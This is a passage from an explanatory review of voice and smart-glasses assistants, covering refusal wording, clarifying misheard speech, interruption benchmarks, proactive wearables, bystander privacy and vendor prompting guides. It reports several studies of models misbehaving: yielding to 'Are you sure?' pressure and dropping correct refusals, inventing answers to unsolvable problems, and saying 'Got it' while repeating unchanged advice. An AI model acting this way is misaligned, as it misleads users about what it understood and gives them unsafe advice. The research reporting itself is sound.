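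People declining invitations on the phone mostly did the reverse, as when Bea softened her refusal and gave a practical reason. But Bea was only turning down coffee, while one of the test prompts asked where to stab someone to paralyse them. Few people would respond to that with thanks or "I don't think I can", and a hedge might make the refusal sound negotiable. Refusing without softening is therefore reasonable for these prompts, but it would be a poor example for an assistant that won't judge a dose. The true reason is then usually that the assistant lacks information, which hardly came up in a test about harmful requests.

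An explicit refusal at the start works well in speech, where "I can't help with that" takes two seconds to say. A listener may mishear "can't", though. Giving a reason would make the meaning clear, but nearly a quarter of the models' refusals didn't include one.

Even on suicide and self-harm, around 40 percent of refusals presented the request or the intention behind it as morally wrong. Li and colleagues contrast this with clinical guidance, which recommends a non-judgemental attitude. In speech, the tone of voice might soften the criticism or make it worse.

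Models also offered other help in 55 percent of refusals and gave some without being asked in 39 percent. In speech, a short offer such as "I can find the nearest pharmacy" takes 2.4 seconds and leaves the choice to the user. In an emergency, though, the assistant should give the number to call without waiting for permission.

These percentages depend on GPT-5.5, which labelled all the responses. Its labels matched people's well on most features but only moderately on whether a reason came first. Still, the researchers found only two refusals that gave a reason first among about 75 they labelled by hand, so the true share is probably small. A voice model that paraphrases a backend's refusal could also change its form. Li and colleagues didn't test how users react to any of these wordings.

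### Asking about what the system misheard

A low confidence score can be a sign that a speech recogniser got a word wrong, but it doesn't show why. If a running tap drowned out the word, the user should repeat it. If the recogniser doesn't know the name of a medicine, hearing it again probably won't help, and the user may need to spell it. A word that the recogniser skipped gets no score at all, which is dangerous when that word is "not".

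Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, built a chained system that tries to identify the cause of a recognition problem. Separate small detectors check the recogniser's internal signals for words garbled by noise, clear words that it fails to recognise because they are unfamiliar or accented, and missing speech. A language model receives the transcript with the suspect parts marked. Depending on the problem, it can ask the user to repeat something, move somewhere quieter, explain a term or spell it. The system can ask up to three questions before it answers.

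On clean recordings of financial calls, the detectors caught 58 percent of the wrong words, compared with 24 percent for a confidence score with about the same number of false alarms. With accented English, they caught 39 percent against 13. The questions then reduced the errors that remained in the transcript:

| Recordings | Errors per 100 words at first | After a language model guessed corrections | After up to three questions |
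|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text, clean | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Indian-accented English | 6.1 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Financial calls with added noise | 17.6 | 17.1 | 12.1 |

On the clean recordings, a language model that chose among the recogniser's alternative transcripts did as well without asking questions. As expected from the rule for when to ask, the questions helped with accents and noise, where the right word often wasn't among the alternatives.

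Detecting an error seems to matter more than diagnosing its cause. When the system misidentified the cause in the noisy recordings, its questions still achieved about 60 percent of the usual improvement. When it missed an error, it asked nothing and the transcript stayed wrong. The component that identifies the type of distortion was especially bad at recognising room echo, and usually classified it as clean sound. This is a problem for a smart speaker on the far side of a kitchen, which picks up echo constantly.

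The questions need improvement. GPT-5.2 rated 141 of them and judged 59 percent natural and 60 percent effective. Peng and colleagues summarise this as about 60 percent being both, but the ratings were separate, so the share that passed both could be anywhere from 19 to 59 percent. GPT-5.2 also wrote the questions and played the user, so people might rate the questions differently.

In one question of about 50 words, or 20 seconds, the system asked the speaker to repeat part of a sentence, move closer to the microphone, confirm a phrase and spell it if it was wrong. After two more questions, the transcript was nearly perfect, but few people would spend that long correcting one sentence. In a failed exchange, the simulated user spelled out the slang word "dunzo", and the system ended up transcribing it as "Zoe".

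The simulated users answered in a clear synthetic voice, which was easier to recognise than the original speech. When the researchers instead cloned the Indian-accented speakers' voices for the replies, the system misheard more of the answers, so the final rate rose from 4.7 to 5.2 errors per 100 words and about a third of the benefit was lost. Kitchen noise would probably affect a real user's answers too.

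### Pauses, interruptions and other voices

Full-Duplex-Bench tests how models handle pauses and overlapping speech. Its first version plays recordings in which the user pauses mid-sentence, finishes a turn or interrupts. It also measures backchannels. Version 1.5 focuses on what happens when someone else makes a sound while the model is talking. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for several models and adds its own.

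In recordings of real conversation, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime wrongly took the turn during 12 percent of pauses, Gemini Live 2.0 during 31 percent, and Moshi during 98 percent. A model that takes the turn too early might refuse the wearer's request before hearing all of it.

The results from version 1.5 show a conflict between being easy to interrupt and being hard to distract. They come from older models, but the problem is general.

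| While the model was talking | Desired response | GPT-4o Realtime | Gemini Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user interrupted | Respond to the user | 78% | 33% |
| The user gave a backchannel | Resume | 70% | 93% |
| Someone spoke to the user | Resume | 2% | 99% |
| A voice spoke in the background | Resume | 4% | 30% |

GPT-4o Realtime stopped speaking about a quarter of a second after an interruption began, so the user, or anyone else in the room, could easily cut short a long refusal. If the user's partner called out that dinner was ready, the model would probably drop its warning about overdose and respond to the partner. Gemini Live would usually have finished the warning. But a user who said "no, I meant the vitamin C" would often have had to listen to the rest of the refusal, because the model returned to its earlier speech after 55 percent of interruptions. Chen and colleagues caution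 that the test sets are small, so differences of a few points mean little.

Newer models are better at stopping. *DUPLEXACT* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on eight actions, such as waiting, ignoring irrelevant speech, stopping and resuming. Just over half of the 4,691 test cases came from recordings of real conversations. The benchmark checks whether the model takes the right action at the right moment, and then whether what it does next makes sense.

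All four commercial models, including GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, stopped every time a user interrupted. They took 1.6 to 2.4 seconds on average to stop, long enough to say another four to six words. Interrupting early would therefore spare the user most of a 24-second refusal, but very little of a six-second one. GPT-Realtime-2.1 also ignored irrelevant speech in 94 percent of cases, so newer models may face less of a trade-off between stopping for interruptions and ignoring irrelevant speech. The tests differ too much to compare these results directly with those for GPT-4o Realtime.

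The models were much worse at adjusting to a listener's reactions. They usually kept talking after a brief comment from the user when they should have. But when the comment called for a shorter or simpler answer, models that kept talking shortened or simplified it only about 5 percent of the time on average. An impatient "yeah, yeah" during a refusal is therefore unlikely to shorten it, and the user will have to say "stop".

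The commercial models also began their replies within the required time in only 28 to 41 percent of cases. All 14 models did worst when they should have replied immediately, doing so 8 percent of the time on average. Users may therefore mistake some late replies for reluctance, even when the assistant is complying. The tests did not include GPT-Live-1, so they can't confirm Speak's report of fewer interruptions.

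The right timing also depends on the kind of conversation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DUPLEXGEN*, had 248 people read unfinished remarks and choose whether an AI should listen, give a backchannel or take the turn at each point. Participants favoured backchannels more in tutoring, planning and interviews, and taking the turn more in negotiation, persuasion and social chat. They were reading text, so they couldn't hear whether the speaker sounded finished. Even so, timing that suits a chat may not suit a question about pills.

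### Corrections in the middle of an answer

A model can stop promptly when interrupted and still ignore what the user said. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by interrupting models with new information, such as a smaller budget, at a fixed delay after they started to answer. It identified three kinds of failure, all of which could happen with the pills.

Suppose the assistant is explaining when the wearer can take two more pills, and the wearer interrupts with "I had two at lunch." In contextual inertia, the assistant says "Got it" but repeats the same advice. In interruption amnesia, it accounts for the lunchtime dose but fails to use an earlier fact, such as the wearer's liver disease. In objective displacement, it talks about the lunchtime dose and never returns to whether the wearer can take two more. Contextual inertia is probably the most dangerous, because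 "Got it" suggests to the wearer that the advice has changed.

In 200 conversations, Grok Voice Agent handled the interruption correctly 48.5 percent of the time, GPT-Realtime 45 percent, Amazon's Nova Sonic 2 26.5 percent and Gemini Live 2.5 16.5 percent. Half of Nova's failures were contextual inertia, while Gemini more often forgot earlier requirements or dropped the original task. A developer using Nova might have the assistant repeat the new fact and say what it changes, as in "Two at lunch, so wait until six." With Gemini, it would be more useful for the assistant to restate the original question.

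The pass rates are low partly because of how the researchers built the test. They ran each conversation with one randomly chosen model and kept it only if a language model flagged a failure. They then replayed the difficult moment to the other models. Ordinary interruptions would presumably cause fewer failures. The marking was also strict, since missing one requirement failed the whole response. The four models each met between 65 and 86 percent of the individual requirements.

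To check whether the interruptions caused the failures, Modi and colleagues reran 48 of the conversations, giving the models the same information after the models had finished speaking. Failures fell from 92 to 55. Some of that drop could come from rerunning conversations that the researchers had chosen because the models failed in them, but it is large enough to suggest that interruptions make corrections harder to follow. For now, a user with an important correction may do better to wait for the assistant to finish if its answer is short.

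EchoChain has better safeguards against artificial results than most of these tests. People who didn't know which model they were judging made the final decisions. The users' voices were clones of recorded actors, and in a listening test people preferred the clone about as often as the original. The situations were less realistic than the voices, because the test had no background noise or side conversations and the simulated users always stated their corrections clearly.

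### When the user questions the answer

After a refusal, users often ask "Are you sure?" or suggest a different answer. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested these follow-ups in text with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used about 5,100 maths problems, half of which lacked information needed to solve them, just as the wearer's question lacks the strength of the tablets.

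The models solved 85 to 98 percent of the solvable problems but responded appropriately to only 18 to 45 percent of the unsolvable ones, usually giving a number anyway. When the researchers asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4o kept over 99 percent of its correct answers to solvable problems, but also about three-quarters of its wrong answers to unsolvable ones. A DeepSeek model corrected roughly half of its wrong answers to unsolvable problems but abandoned over 40 percent of its correct answers to solvable ones. A user who heard only the first reply couldn't predict whether asking the question would correct a mistake or undo a right answer.

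Some models also gave up correct refusals. When a model had rightly declined to give a number, the researchers asked, "Shouldn't it be 36?" Microsoft's Phi-4 then gave a wrong response 23 percent of the time, and DeepSeek 31 percent. When the researchers only asked Phi-4 whether it was sure, the rate was about 3 percent. These are older text models answering maths problems, so the rates won't apply to a current voice assistant. But a test that ends after the first refusal would count these cases as successes.

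In speech, users have an extra reason to ask "Are you sure?", because they may have misheard. If an assistant says it can't judge a dose and the user thinks it said "You can take two more", the user may only want it to repeat itself. The assistant should repeat that it can't judge the dose and explain why. If it treats the question as a challenge and changes its answer, it could tell the user to go ahead after correctly refusing.

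## Trials of wearable assistants that speak without being asked

Benchmarks for speech models usually start with something the user says, but an assistant in earbuds or glasses may speak first, so it has to decide whether to speak. Speaking may interrupt a conversation or a job that needs both hands. The assistant also has information that a kitchen speaker lacks. For example, if the camera in a pair of glasses shows the pill bottle, the assistant may not need to ask which pills the wearer means. But the camera and microphones also pick up people nearby who never agreed to it.

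*MemoProAgent* (2026) tests whether models can watch first-person video and, without being asked, give reminders based on the wearer's past. GPT-5.3-Chat scored 96 percent when the researchers supplied the relevant memory at the right moment. Its score fell to 38 percent without the right timing and to 15 percent without the memory.

### One to three words in the ear

Chen, Batchelder and colleagues (2025) built LlamaPIE, an assistant that whispers to the wearer while they talk to someone else. For example, if the wearer can't remember a colleague's name in an interview, LlamaPIE might supply it. The whispers are one to three words long and come through a bone-conduction headset, which leaves the ears open.

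Two language models control when the assistant speaks. A small one follows the conversation and, at each half-second of silence, predicts whether the wearer needs help. If so, it calls a larger model, which produces either a whisper or a marker that means "say nothing". In 100 recorded practice interviews, the small model called the larger one 222 times, and the larger one returned the marker in 121 of those cases. After the researchers trained the larger model on more examples of silence, it whispered 28 times instead of 101. The whispers were no more useful on average, and GPT-4o's mean rating of them fell slightly, from 3.68 to 3.43 out of 5.

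LlamaPIE gives reminders and social cues but doesn't ask questions, because the wearer would have to answer them aloud in front of the other person. Wearers can decline a whisper only by ignoring it. The whispers are also so short that LlamaPIE can hardly hedge, since adding "possibly" to a one-word answer doubles its length. Its main option when unsure is therefore to stay silent.

Fifteen people read about a subject such as DNA computing for a few minutes, then answered questions about it in conversation. Without help, they got 37 percent right and took 3.3 seconds on average to start answering. With LlamaPIE, they got 87 percent right and took 4.9 seconds. When they looked things up with GPT-4o on a screen, they got 89 percent right but took 13.4 seconds, and they found it much more disruptive (4.7 out of 5, against 2.4 for LlamaPIE). Five people also used GPT-4o by voice, and participants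 said this disrupted the conversation further because others could hear their queries.

Everyone did the unassisted round first, so practice may explain a little of the improvement. The test also suited LlamaPIE, because a couple of words can answer a factual question about a passage. An answer that short would be less helpful to someone asking whether to take two more pills.

### Answering with a nod

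A headset with a display can show a question silently, and its wearer can answer without speaking. *Sensible Agent* (Lee, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an augmented-reality headset, which adds text and images to the wearer's view.

Sensible Agent asks in one of three ways, depending on how sure it is about what the wearer wants. For a very likely, low-stakes action, it shows only an icon, such as a menu symbol in a restaurant. If one action seems likely but needs the wearer's agreement, it asks a yes-or-no question. If several actions seem plausible, it offers a short list. It can display the question, speak it, or both. The wearer can accept by nodding, giving a thumbs-up or humming "uh-huh", and decline by shaking their head, giving a thumbs-down or humming "mm-mm". In noisy places, it turns off voice answers.

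The researchers based these choices on a survey in which 40 people each imagined 24 situations. Respondents most often wanted a list in unfamiliar places and a yes-or-no question when they were in a hurry. They chose icons 40 percent of the time in socially sensitive situations, compared with 22 percent overall. They rarely stuck to one format for an activity, so a single setting for each user wouldn't suit most of them.

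Ten colleagues of the researchers then compared the prototype with an ordinary voice assistant. Interactions with Sensible Agent took longer, at 28.5 seconds against 16.4, but participants preferred it and rated the effort at 20 out of 100, compared with 67 for the voice assistant. A decision rule that measures the burden of a question only in seconds would not capture this difference in effort. Sensible Agent may have felt easier because the wearer doesn't have to put a request into words.

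The trial didn't test when the assistant should stay silent, because an experimenter triggered the prompt only after participants tapped the headset to show they were ready. In real use, the prompt might come while the wearer is stepping off a kerb.

Silent answers can also be misread. The headset treated a long look at an option as a choice, and five participants said this sometimes interfered with reading the options. Three wanted a sign that the system had registered their answer. Nods are also ambiguous. A wearer may nod at a friend while the headset is asking a question, and Lee and colleagues note that people may nod unintentionally while saying "no". A stray nod that opens a menu does little harm, but a payment should require an answer that people are unlikely to give by accident.

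### Waiting for a free moment

Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMemAssist*, used glasses to estimate when a wearer has attention to spare. Their system keeps a rough model of the wearer's working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, based on what the camera and microphones have just picked up. When a language model proposes a spoken message, the system calculates its utility:

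utility = (0.6 × importance + 0.4 × relevance) − (displacement + interference)

Each of the four quantities runs from 0 to 1. Displacement is the value of whatever the message might push out of the wearer's mind. Interference is higher when the message has little to do with what the wearer has just heard. If the utility is above 0.75, the assistant speaks at once. If it is above 0 but no higher than 0.75, the assistant holds the message and recalculates later. If it is 0 or below, the assistant discards the message.

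Suppose the wearer is laying a table and puts a wine bottle too near the edge. A warning with importance and relevance of 0.9 has a value of 0.9. If the two costs add up to 0.1, the utility is 0.8 and the assistant speaks. If a friend has just asked how many eggs are in the fridge, the costs might rise to 0.5. The utility is then 0.4, so the assistant holds the warning until the wearer has counted the eggs.

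The formula handles emergencies badly. Pu and colleagues give a fire alarm as an example of an importance of 0.9. If the alarm's relevance to laying the table is only 0.3, a message about it has a value of 0.66, which is too low for immediate delivery even with no penalty for interrupting. The researchers acknowledge that urgent messages may need to override the rule.

Twelve people did tasks such as packing for a trip, with help from either ProMemAssist or a language model instructed to avoid needless interruptions. ProMemAssist delivered 130 messages immediately, deferred 31 and discarded 57. The other system delivered 332. Participants responded positively, by acting on a message or acknowledging it, 32 times with ProMemAssist and 31 times with the other system. ProMemAssist got about as many positive responses with far fewer interruptions, although three-quarters of its messages still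 got no positive response.

Participants also reported less frustration with ProMemAssist (2.3 out of 7, against 3.1). This was the only significant difference among ten ratings, so it could be due to chance. Ratings of how well each system timed its help did not differ significantly.

ProMemAssist didn't ask questions, and users had no way to tell it "not now", an option the researchers suggest adding. Five of the 12 users felt that they lacked control over it. The trial could measure needless speech, but it couldn't count the times when ProMemAssist should have spoken and didn't, because people could do the tasks in many valid ways and there was no list of correct moments to help.

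### Letting the surroundings fill in the question

Glasses can also use what is in view and the wearer's habits to reduce how much the wearer has to say. In *SpeechLess*, Kim, Jadeja and colleagues (2026) designed an assistant that stores earlier requests along with the place, time and object in view. Someone who has asked "When does the next M11 bus arrive?" at the same stop can later say just "bus?" or press a button and say nothing. If the assistant is unsure, it asks for a yes or no and gives its reason, and the wearer can reject the guess.

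In a laboratory test with 18 people, the assistant answered 95 percent of full questions correctly. It inferred the right intention 87 percent of the time from partial questions and 83 percent of the time when the user said nothing. An error rate of about one in six may be acceptable for bus times but not for pills, especially since the same bottle could prompt several different questions and the assistant can't tell from silence which one the user has.

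*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that an earlier assistant called Satori could give wrong guidance when actions happened outside the camera's view, but that frequent requests for confirmation could interrupt the task. The survey suggests matching the check to the uncertainty and the consequences. The assistant may only need to look again at an unclear object, but it may need the wearer's explicit permission to operate a connected device.

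### Meta's cooking demonstration

At its September 2025 keynote, Meta demonstrated Live AI, which lets people hold a continuing conversation with an assistant that receives live video from their glasses. A cook wearing the glasses asked for help with a Korean-inspired steak sauce. According to the transcript in Mediaite's *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Live Demo Implodes During Keynote at Meta Conference*, the assistant began listing ingredients, and the cook interrupted with "What do I do first?"

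Five seconds of silence followed. The cook repeated the question, and the assistant replied that he had already combined the base ingredients and should now grate a pear. Fortune (2025) reported that he hadn't started the sauce. He asked "What do I do first?" again and got nearly the same answer. He then suggested the Wi-Fi might be at fault and handed back to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

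Repeating the question after the silence made sense, because the cook couldn't tell whether the assistant had heard him. Repeating it after the wrong answer was less useful, because the same five words didn't identify the assistant's mistake about the sauce. Saying "I haven't mixed anything yet" would have taken two seconds and identified the mistake exactly. The cook may not have wanted to contradict his host's product on stage.

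The cook asked about the first step, which suggested he hadn't finished it, and he asked again straight after getting an answer. A person would probably have realised from this that something was wrong. The assistant could have checked the camera view or asked "Is anything in the bowl yet?", but it only reworded its instruction. It also stated its guess about the sauce as a fact, when a hedge might have prompted the cook to correct it.

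UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025) reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different explanation for the failure, which had been blamed on the Wi-Fi. According to Bosworth, when the cook said "Hey Meta, start Live AI", the venue's loudspeakers carried the phrase to every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. They all started Live AI and overloaded the server Meta had set aside for the demonstration.

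An overloaded server could explain the silence, but not why the assistant acted as if the cook had already mixed the ingredients. UploadVR suggests that the server may have sent stored answers from a rehearsal, or that Meta may have partly faked the demonstration. Alternatively, the model may have treated the recipe steps it had begun reading out as steps the cook had completed. The transcript doesn't show which explanation is right, and one failure on stage is too little evidence to estimate how often the product fails in a kitchen.

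### What silence hides

When nobody needs help, staying silent lets an assistant be cautious without burdening the wearer. But a wearer who hears a refusal at least knows to look for help elsewhere. Participants in the ProMemAssist trial didn't hear about the 57 messages the system discarded, so they couldn't object to those decisions.

Holding back unprompted warnings becomes riskier once people rely on them. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a wearer reaching for a painkiller has already taken the full daily dose. If the glasses warn of this 90 percent of the time and never give a false alarm, the chance is only about 0.2 percent when they stay silent, so the wearer has some reason to feel reassured. If the glasses hold back half of these warnings because the wearer is busy talking, the same silence leaves a chance of about 1 percent, roughly five times as high.

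After a direct question, silence is even harder to interpret. *VisionClaw* (2026) tested glasses that carry out spoken commands by using a computer's browser, files and other tools. The median wait for a response was 12.2 seconds, and 2 percent of interactions got no response. For the first ten seconds or so, users would have had little way to tell whether an answer was coming. An assistant that decides not to answer a direct question should therefore say so, even if only in three or four words.

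When the assistant decides not to speak, it could add the unprompted message to a list on the wearer's phone. The wearer could check the list later for anything they had missed and change the settings. This wouldn't help with urgent warnings, and a long list would become another chore, but developers could use it as evidence of missed chances to help.

*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* warns against treating every dismissal as a permanent preference. A wearer who shakes their head at a medication reminder during dinner may want it again at ten o'clock. Ignoring a message is even weaker evidence of a lasting preference, because the wearer may not have heard it.

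### Private questions in public places

Before designing SpeechLess, Kim and colleagues had eight people wear Ray-Ban Meta glasses for a week, for at least six hours a day. Participants avoided speaking to the assistant in places such as libraries, classrooms and offices, even when they needed help. (The number given in the paper is nine, which can't be right for a group of eight.) One participant reported that when they spoke aloud by themselves, bystanders thought they were asking a person for help.

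A clarifying question adds to this problem by making someone speak more when they are trying to say as little as possible. Showing the question on a display and accepting a nod as the answer would help, since bystanders might see the nod but wouldn't know the question. Many people may prefer a display anyway. In a study of *Pro²Assist* (2026), which gives step-by-step help through glasses, 12 of the 20 participants preferred text on the display.

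Glasses without a display can send private information to the wearer's phone and say "It's on your phone." The phrase takes under two seconds to say and, unlike a refusal that names a drug, doesn't reveal the subject.

SpeechLess made public use easier in a week-long trial of a phone version. The 13 participants rated the difficulty of speaking aloud in public at 4.3 out of 7 with full questions and 2.6 with partial or silent ones. Kim and colleagues chose phones because glasses themselves attract attention, so the result may not apply to glasses.

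### People who never agreed to take part

An assistant that listens for chances to help has to process what other people say. LlamaPIE follows both sides of a conversation, and Chen and colleagues assume that everyone present has consented. They ran it on a nearby computer to avoid sending conversations to the cloud. This reduces the risk of a leak, but the other person may still not know that software is analysing their words. The researchers suggest that a visible headset could discourage misuse. However, many people wear earbuds just to listen to music, so seeing one gives others little reason to suspect that an assistant is listening.

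*The Pen* (2026) describes an ear-worn assistant that people use for a short task and then disengage. Its shape and feedback make the limits of its use clear. Bystanders can understand this more easily than continuous listening, but the assistant can't warn the wearer about events that happen while it is off.

Bystanders can also cause errors. Pu and colleagues found that ProMemAssist sometimes recorded information prompted by the experimenter's actions instead of the wearer's. In a home, glasses that made this mistake could count two painkillers taken by the wearer's partner towards the wearer's dose. It would then be worth interrupting the wearer to ask, "Did you take those, or did someone else?"

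A different problem arises when the wearer looks at a stranger and asks, "Who is that?" A wrong answer could lead the wearer to accuse the wrong person, and even a correct one could help a stalker. As with the intruder who wants the front door unlocked, asking for a reason wouldn't help much. The stranger has the most to lose but gets no say through the wearer's nod or a confirmation.

If the assistant won't identify strangers, it should refuse at once. Asking "The woman in red or the man beside her?" would suggest that it was willing to, as "Which one?" did in the robot experiments. Saying "I don't identify strangers" takes 1.6 seconds. If the assistant uses open speakers, the stranger might hear the refusal and learn that the wearer had tried to identify them. This could start an argument, but some strangers would want to know.

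Reminding the wearer of a name they already know is different from identifying a stranger, and is one of LlamaPIE's intended uses. The assistant might find the name in the wearer's meeting notes without searching for the person's face. But it could still expose something private if it whispered where they had met or picked the wrong person. The trials of LlamaPIE, Sensible Agent, ProMemAssist and SpeechLess did not test how people respond when an assistant refuses to identify someone, so the best wording for such a refusal is still a guess.

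### An hour in the lab and months of wear

Most of these trials were short, and the longest had very few participants.

| Trial | People | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaPIE | 15 | A few short conversations each |
| Sensible Agent | 10 | About 45 minutes |
| ProMemAssist | 12 | About an hour |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses, before SpeechLess | 8 | One week |
| VisionClaw | About 4 | 5 to 19 days of active use |

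Users of *VisionClaw* started each interaction by voice, so it didn't speak unprompted. They used it actively for 55 days in total, an average of 13.8 days per person, which implies four participants.

Many participants also had more experience with wearable devices than a typical buyer would. ProMemAssist's participants were research engineers and scientists who knew such devices well, and Sensible Agent's had all used augmented-reality headsets before. This experience may have made them more forgiving of a prototype, or better at working out how to respond to it.

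People may tolerate interruptions in an hour-long study that they would not accept at home. ProMemAssist gave 130 messages over 24 tasks of about three minutes each, or roughly one every 32 seconds. The other system spoke about every 13 seconds. Even ProMemAssist's rate would mean more than 100 messages an hour. A product would have to speak far less often, and results at these rates can't show which messages people would still want at a lower one.

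Reliance on an assistant also takes time to develop. LlamaPIE more than doubled the share of correct answers, but the study didn't test what people remembered afterwards. Someone who hears names whispered every day might stop trying to learn them. They might also gain the confidence to go to more social events. To find out, researchers would need to follow people for months, including periods without the device.

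Rare harms are hard to detect in a small trial. VisionClaw's users had 555 interactions. Even if none of these had caused serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about one in 185, using the standard 95 percent upper limit for an event that hasn't occurred. At the trial's average of ten interactions a day, that would be one serious harm about every two and a half weeks.

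## Developers' written rules and live safeguards

Companies that sell voice models learn from far more conversations than a trial with a dozen people can provide, and they put some of what they learn into advice for developers who build on those models. OpenAI's prompting guide for its Realtime voice models is a detailed example. It recommends starting with a short prompt (the written instructions a model receives before the conversation starts) and adding instructions only for behaviour that fails in testing, so its sample instructions are good clues to what has gone wrong in practice. They are weaker evidence of how products behave, because developers can ignore them and models don't always comply. Google, Amazon, Apple and Anthropic set their own rules, which can't be inferred from OpenAI's.

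### When the words are unclear

OpenAI wants the model to act only on audio it can understand with confidence. In one example, a caller says "Check order three one" and the sound cuts off. The assistant should say that it heard only part of the number and ask for it digit by digit, rather than say it is checking order 31. The model also shouldn't reason about what an unclear caller might have said, because the caller would wait in silence for a guess.

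Under the guide, the model should also ask only one question at a time, because answers to several can blend together, and it shouldn't ask for a repeat the same way twice. People also tend to make their second request more specific, as the listener did when trying to work out where somebody's cousin taught.

But the guide's sample request, "Sorry, could you repeat that clearly?", is about as unspecific as "huh?" because it doesn't identify the word the assistant missed. "Clearly" also implies that the user spoke unclearly, when the problem may have been noise from a running tap. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, a separate guide for the full-duplex model, has a better example: "Was the last letter B or D?" But those two letters sound alike, so the assistant could easily mishear the answer too. "B as in Bravo, or D as in Delta?" takes 3.6 seconds instead of 2.8 and should get an answer that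 is easier to recognise.

The Realtime guide's sample instructions also tell the model to treat audio as unclear whenever it is unsure of the exact words. This rule suits customer service, where one wrong digit can bring up the wrong account. In a kitchen it would lead to far too many questions, since most of the ambiguous requests in Amazon's study of Alexa didn't need a clarifying question.

For order numbers and similar codes, OpenAI recommends reading the value back digit by digit ("8… 3… 5… 2… 1"), because saying it as one number can hide an error. If the user corrects one digit, the assistant should repeat the full number. Confirming five digits this way takes about five seconds, and a ten-digit phone number takes about seven. That delay is reasonable before an account change, but on a train, anyone near an open speaker can hear the number.

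### Confirming by risk

The Realtime guide sets a default for each kind of action.

| What the assistant is about to do | Default |
|---|---|
| Look up something low-risk | Go ahead once the request is clear |
| Look up something by an exact number or code | Confirm the number first |
| Send a message | Draft or summarise it first |
| Change an account | Confirm first |
| Buy, cancel or pay | Confirm the amount, the target and the consequence |
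| Do something irreversible or high-impact | Confirm explicitly, and offer escalation where appropriate |

These defaults depend mainly on how much harm a mistake would do and hardly at all on how likely one is. The rule for when to ask uses both, but a developer who doubts the model's confidence scores has good reason to make the assistant confirm every payment. In the guide's example, when a user asks the assistant to charge their card for the remaining balance, it states the amount, $248.16, and asks whether to proceed. This takes about ten seconds to say, which is worth the time to catch a wrong charge.

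Replacing the table with one sentence could make an assistant ask too often or act too quickly. OpenAI warns against "Always ask for confirmation before doing anything", because its newer model follows instructions more literally and may then ask before harmless lookups, such as checking an order's status. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026), written for an earlier model, tried to prevent needless questions by telling the model not to ask for any confirmation and to "Be proactive". It then advised softening "proactive" if the model started acting too quickly. OpenAI seems to have seen both mistakes, and a few words in a prompt were apparently enough to cause either.

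Even the graded rules are too strict for a kitchen speaker. The sample instructions require a summary and a clear yes before any action that changes something, which includes setting a timer. It is quicker for the speaker to start the timer and say "Fifty minutes, starting now", and the user can correct it. OpenAI does tell developers to tailor the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) provides a useful test for doing so, listing favouring reversible actions and reducing bad surprises among the things a model should weigh before it acts.

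Requiring a clear yes is sound where a confirmation is needed, because people often decline without saying "no". ChatGPT is stricter. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, users must approve actions that need approval with on-screen controls, not by speaking. The page gives no reason, but one plausible reason is that a microphone can pick up somebody else's "yes". Another is that the assistant can apply a real "yes" to the wrong question, as it may have done with Emma's "absolutely". A tap on the screen avoids both problems, but it doesn't suit someone who is using voice because their hands are covered in flour. A speaker without a screen would have to pass the request to a phone or accept a spoken yes.

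With GPT-Live, OpenAI leaves confirmations to the developer's application, meaning the ordinary software around the model. The application can block a payment until it has approval, whatever the model outputs. This is safer than relying on a prompt, though the developer still has to decide what counts as approval.

### Asking or assuming

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave in text and speech. In one of its examples, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. To avoid this, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and ask "as appropriate", a phrase that does not specify when it should ask.

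In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline in an earlier version of the Model Spec. Guidelines have the lowest authority of any instruction in the Model Spec, and a developer or user can override them even implicitly. A company could therefore configure a speaker to almost never ask clarifying questions, as long as it stayed within the higher-level safety rules.

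Under the Model Spec, a model that can't tell whether the user has changed the subject should assume the earlier conversation is still relevant when that is plausible. The time between messages is one of the cues, and it matters more for an assistant that stays on all day than for a chat window. If the wearer says "And two more?" ten seconds after a question about pills, they probably mean pills. If they say it three hours later while standing at the stove, they may mean potatoes, and the assistant should ask.

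OpenAI also commits to giving ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. A blanket refusal to discuss doses would fit badly with that commitment, since the daily limit for acetaminophen is safety-critical. The Model Spec gives wrong medication doses as an example of a harmful error, and expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm. For the wearer with the pill bottle, both points favour stating the general limit and adding that the assistant can't read the strength.

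### Staying silent on purpose

Voice models tend to answer whatever they hear, including televisions and hold music. To prevent this, the Realtime guide suggests giving the model a tool (a program it can call) named `wait_for_user`. The tool performs no action, but calling it lets the model end its turn without speaking and keep listening. The sample instructions also forbid remarks such as "I'm here" and "I didn't catch that" after the model calls the tool, presumably because models had been making them when no one was there.

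OpenAI reserves the tool for sound that isn't meant for the assistant. If the user is clearly addressing the assistant but the words are unintelligible, the model should ask for clarification. However, under the sample instructions for unclear audio, the model should also ask when the audio is "silent" or "noisy". A developer who copies both sets of instructions therefore tells the model both to speak and to stay quiet when the audio is silent. According to the guide, conflicting rules make this model behave worse.

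OpenAI's advice on coughs has also changed. In the *Realtime Prompting Guide*'s example, the model asks for clarification after hearing a very loud cough, and OpenAI presents this as the intended result of the instruction. The later guide, *Prompting GPT-Live*, includes a sample instruction not to treat a cough as a new request. This advice is better, because people don't normally ask for clarification when someone coughs.

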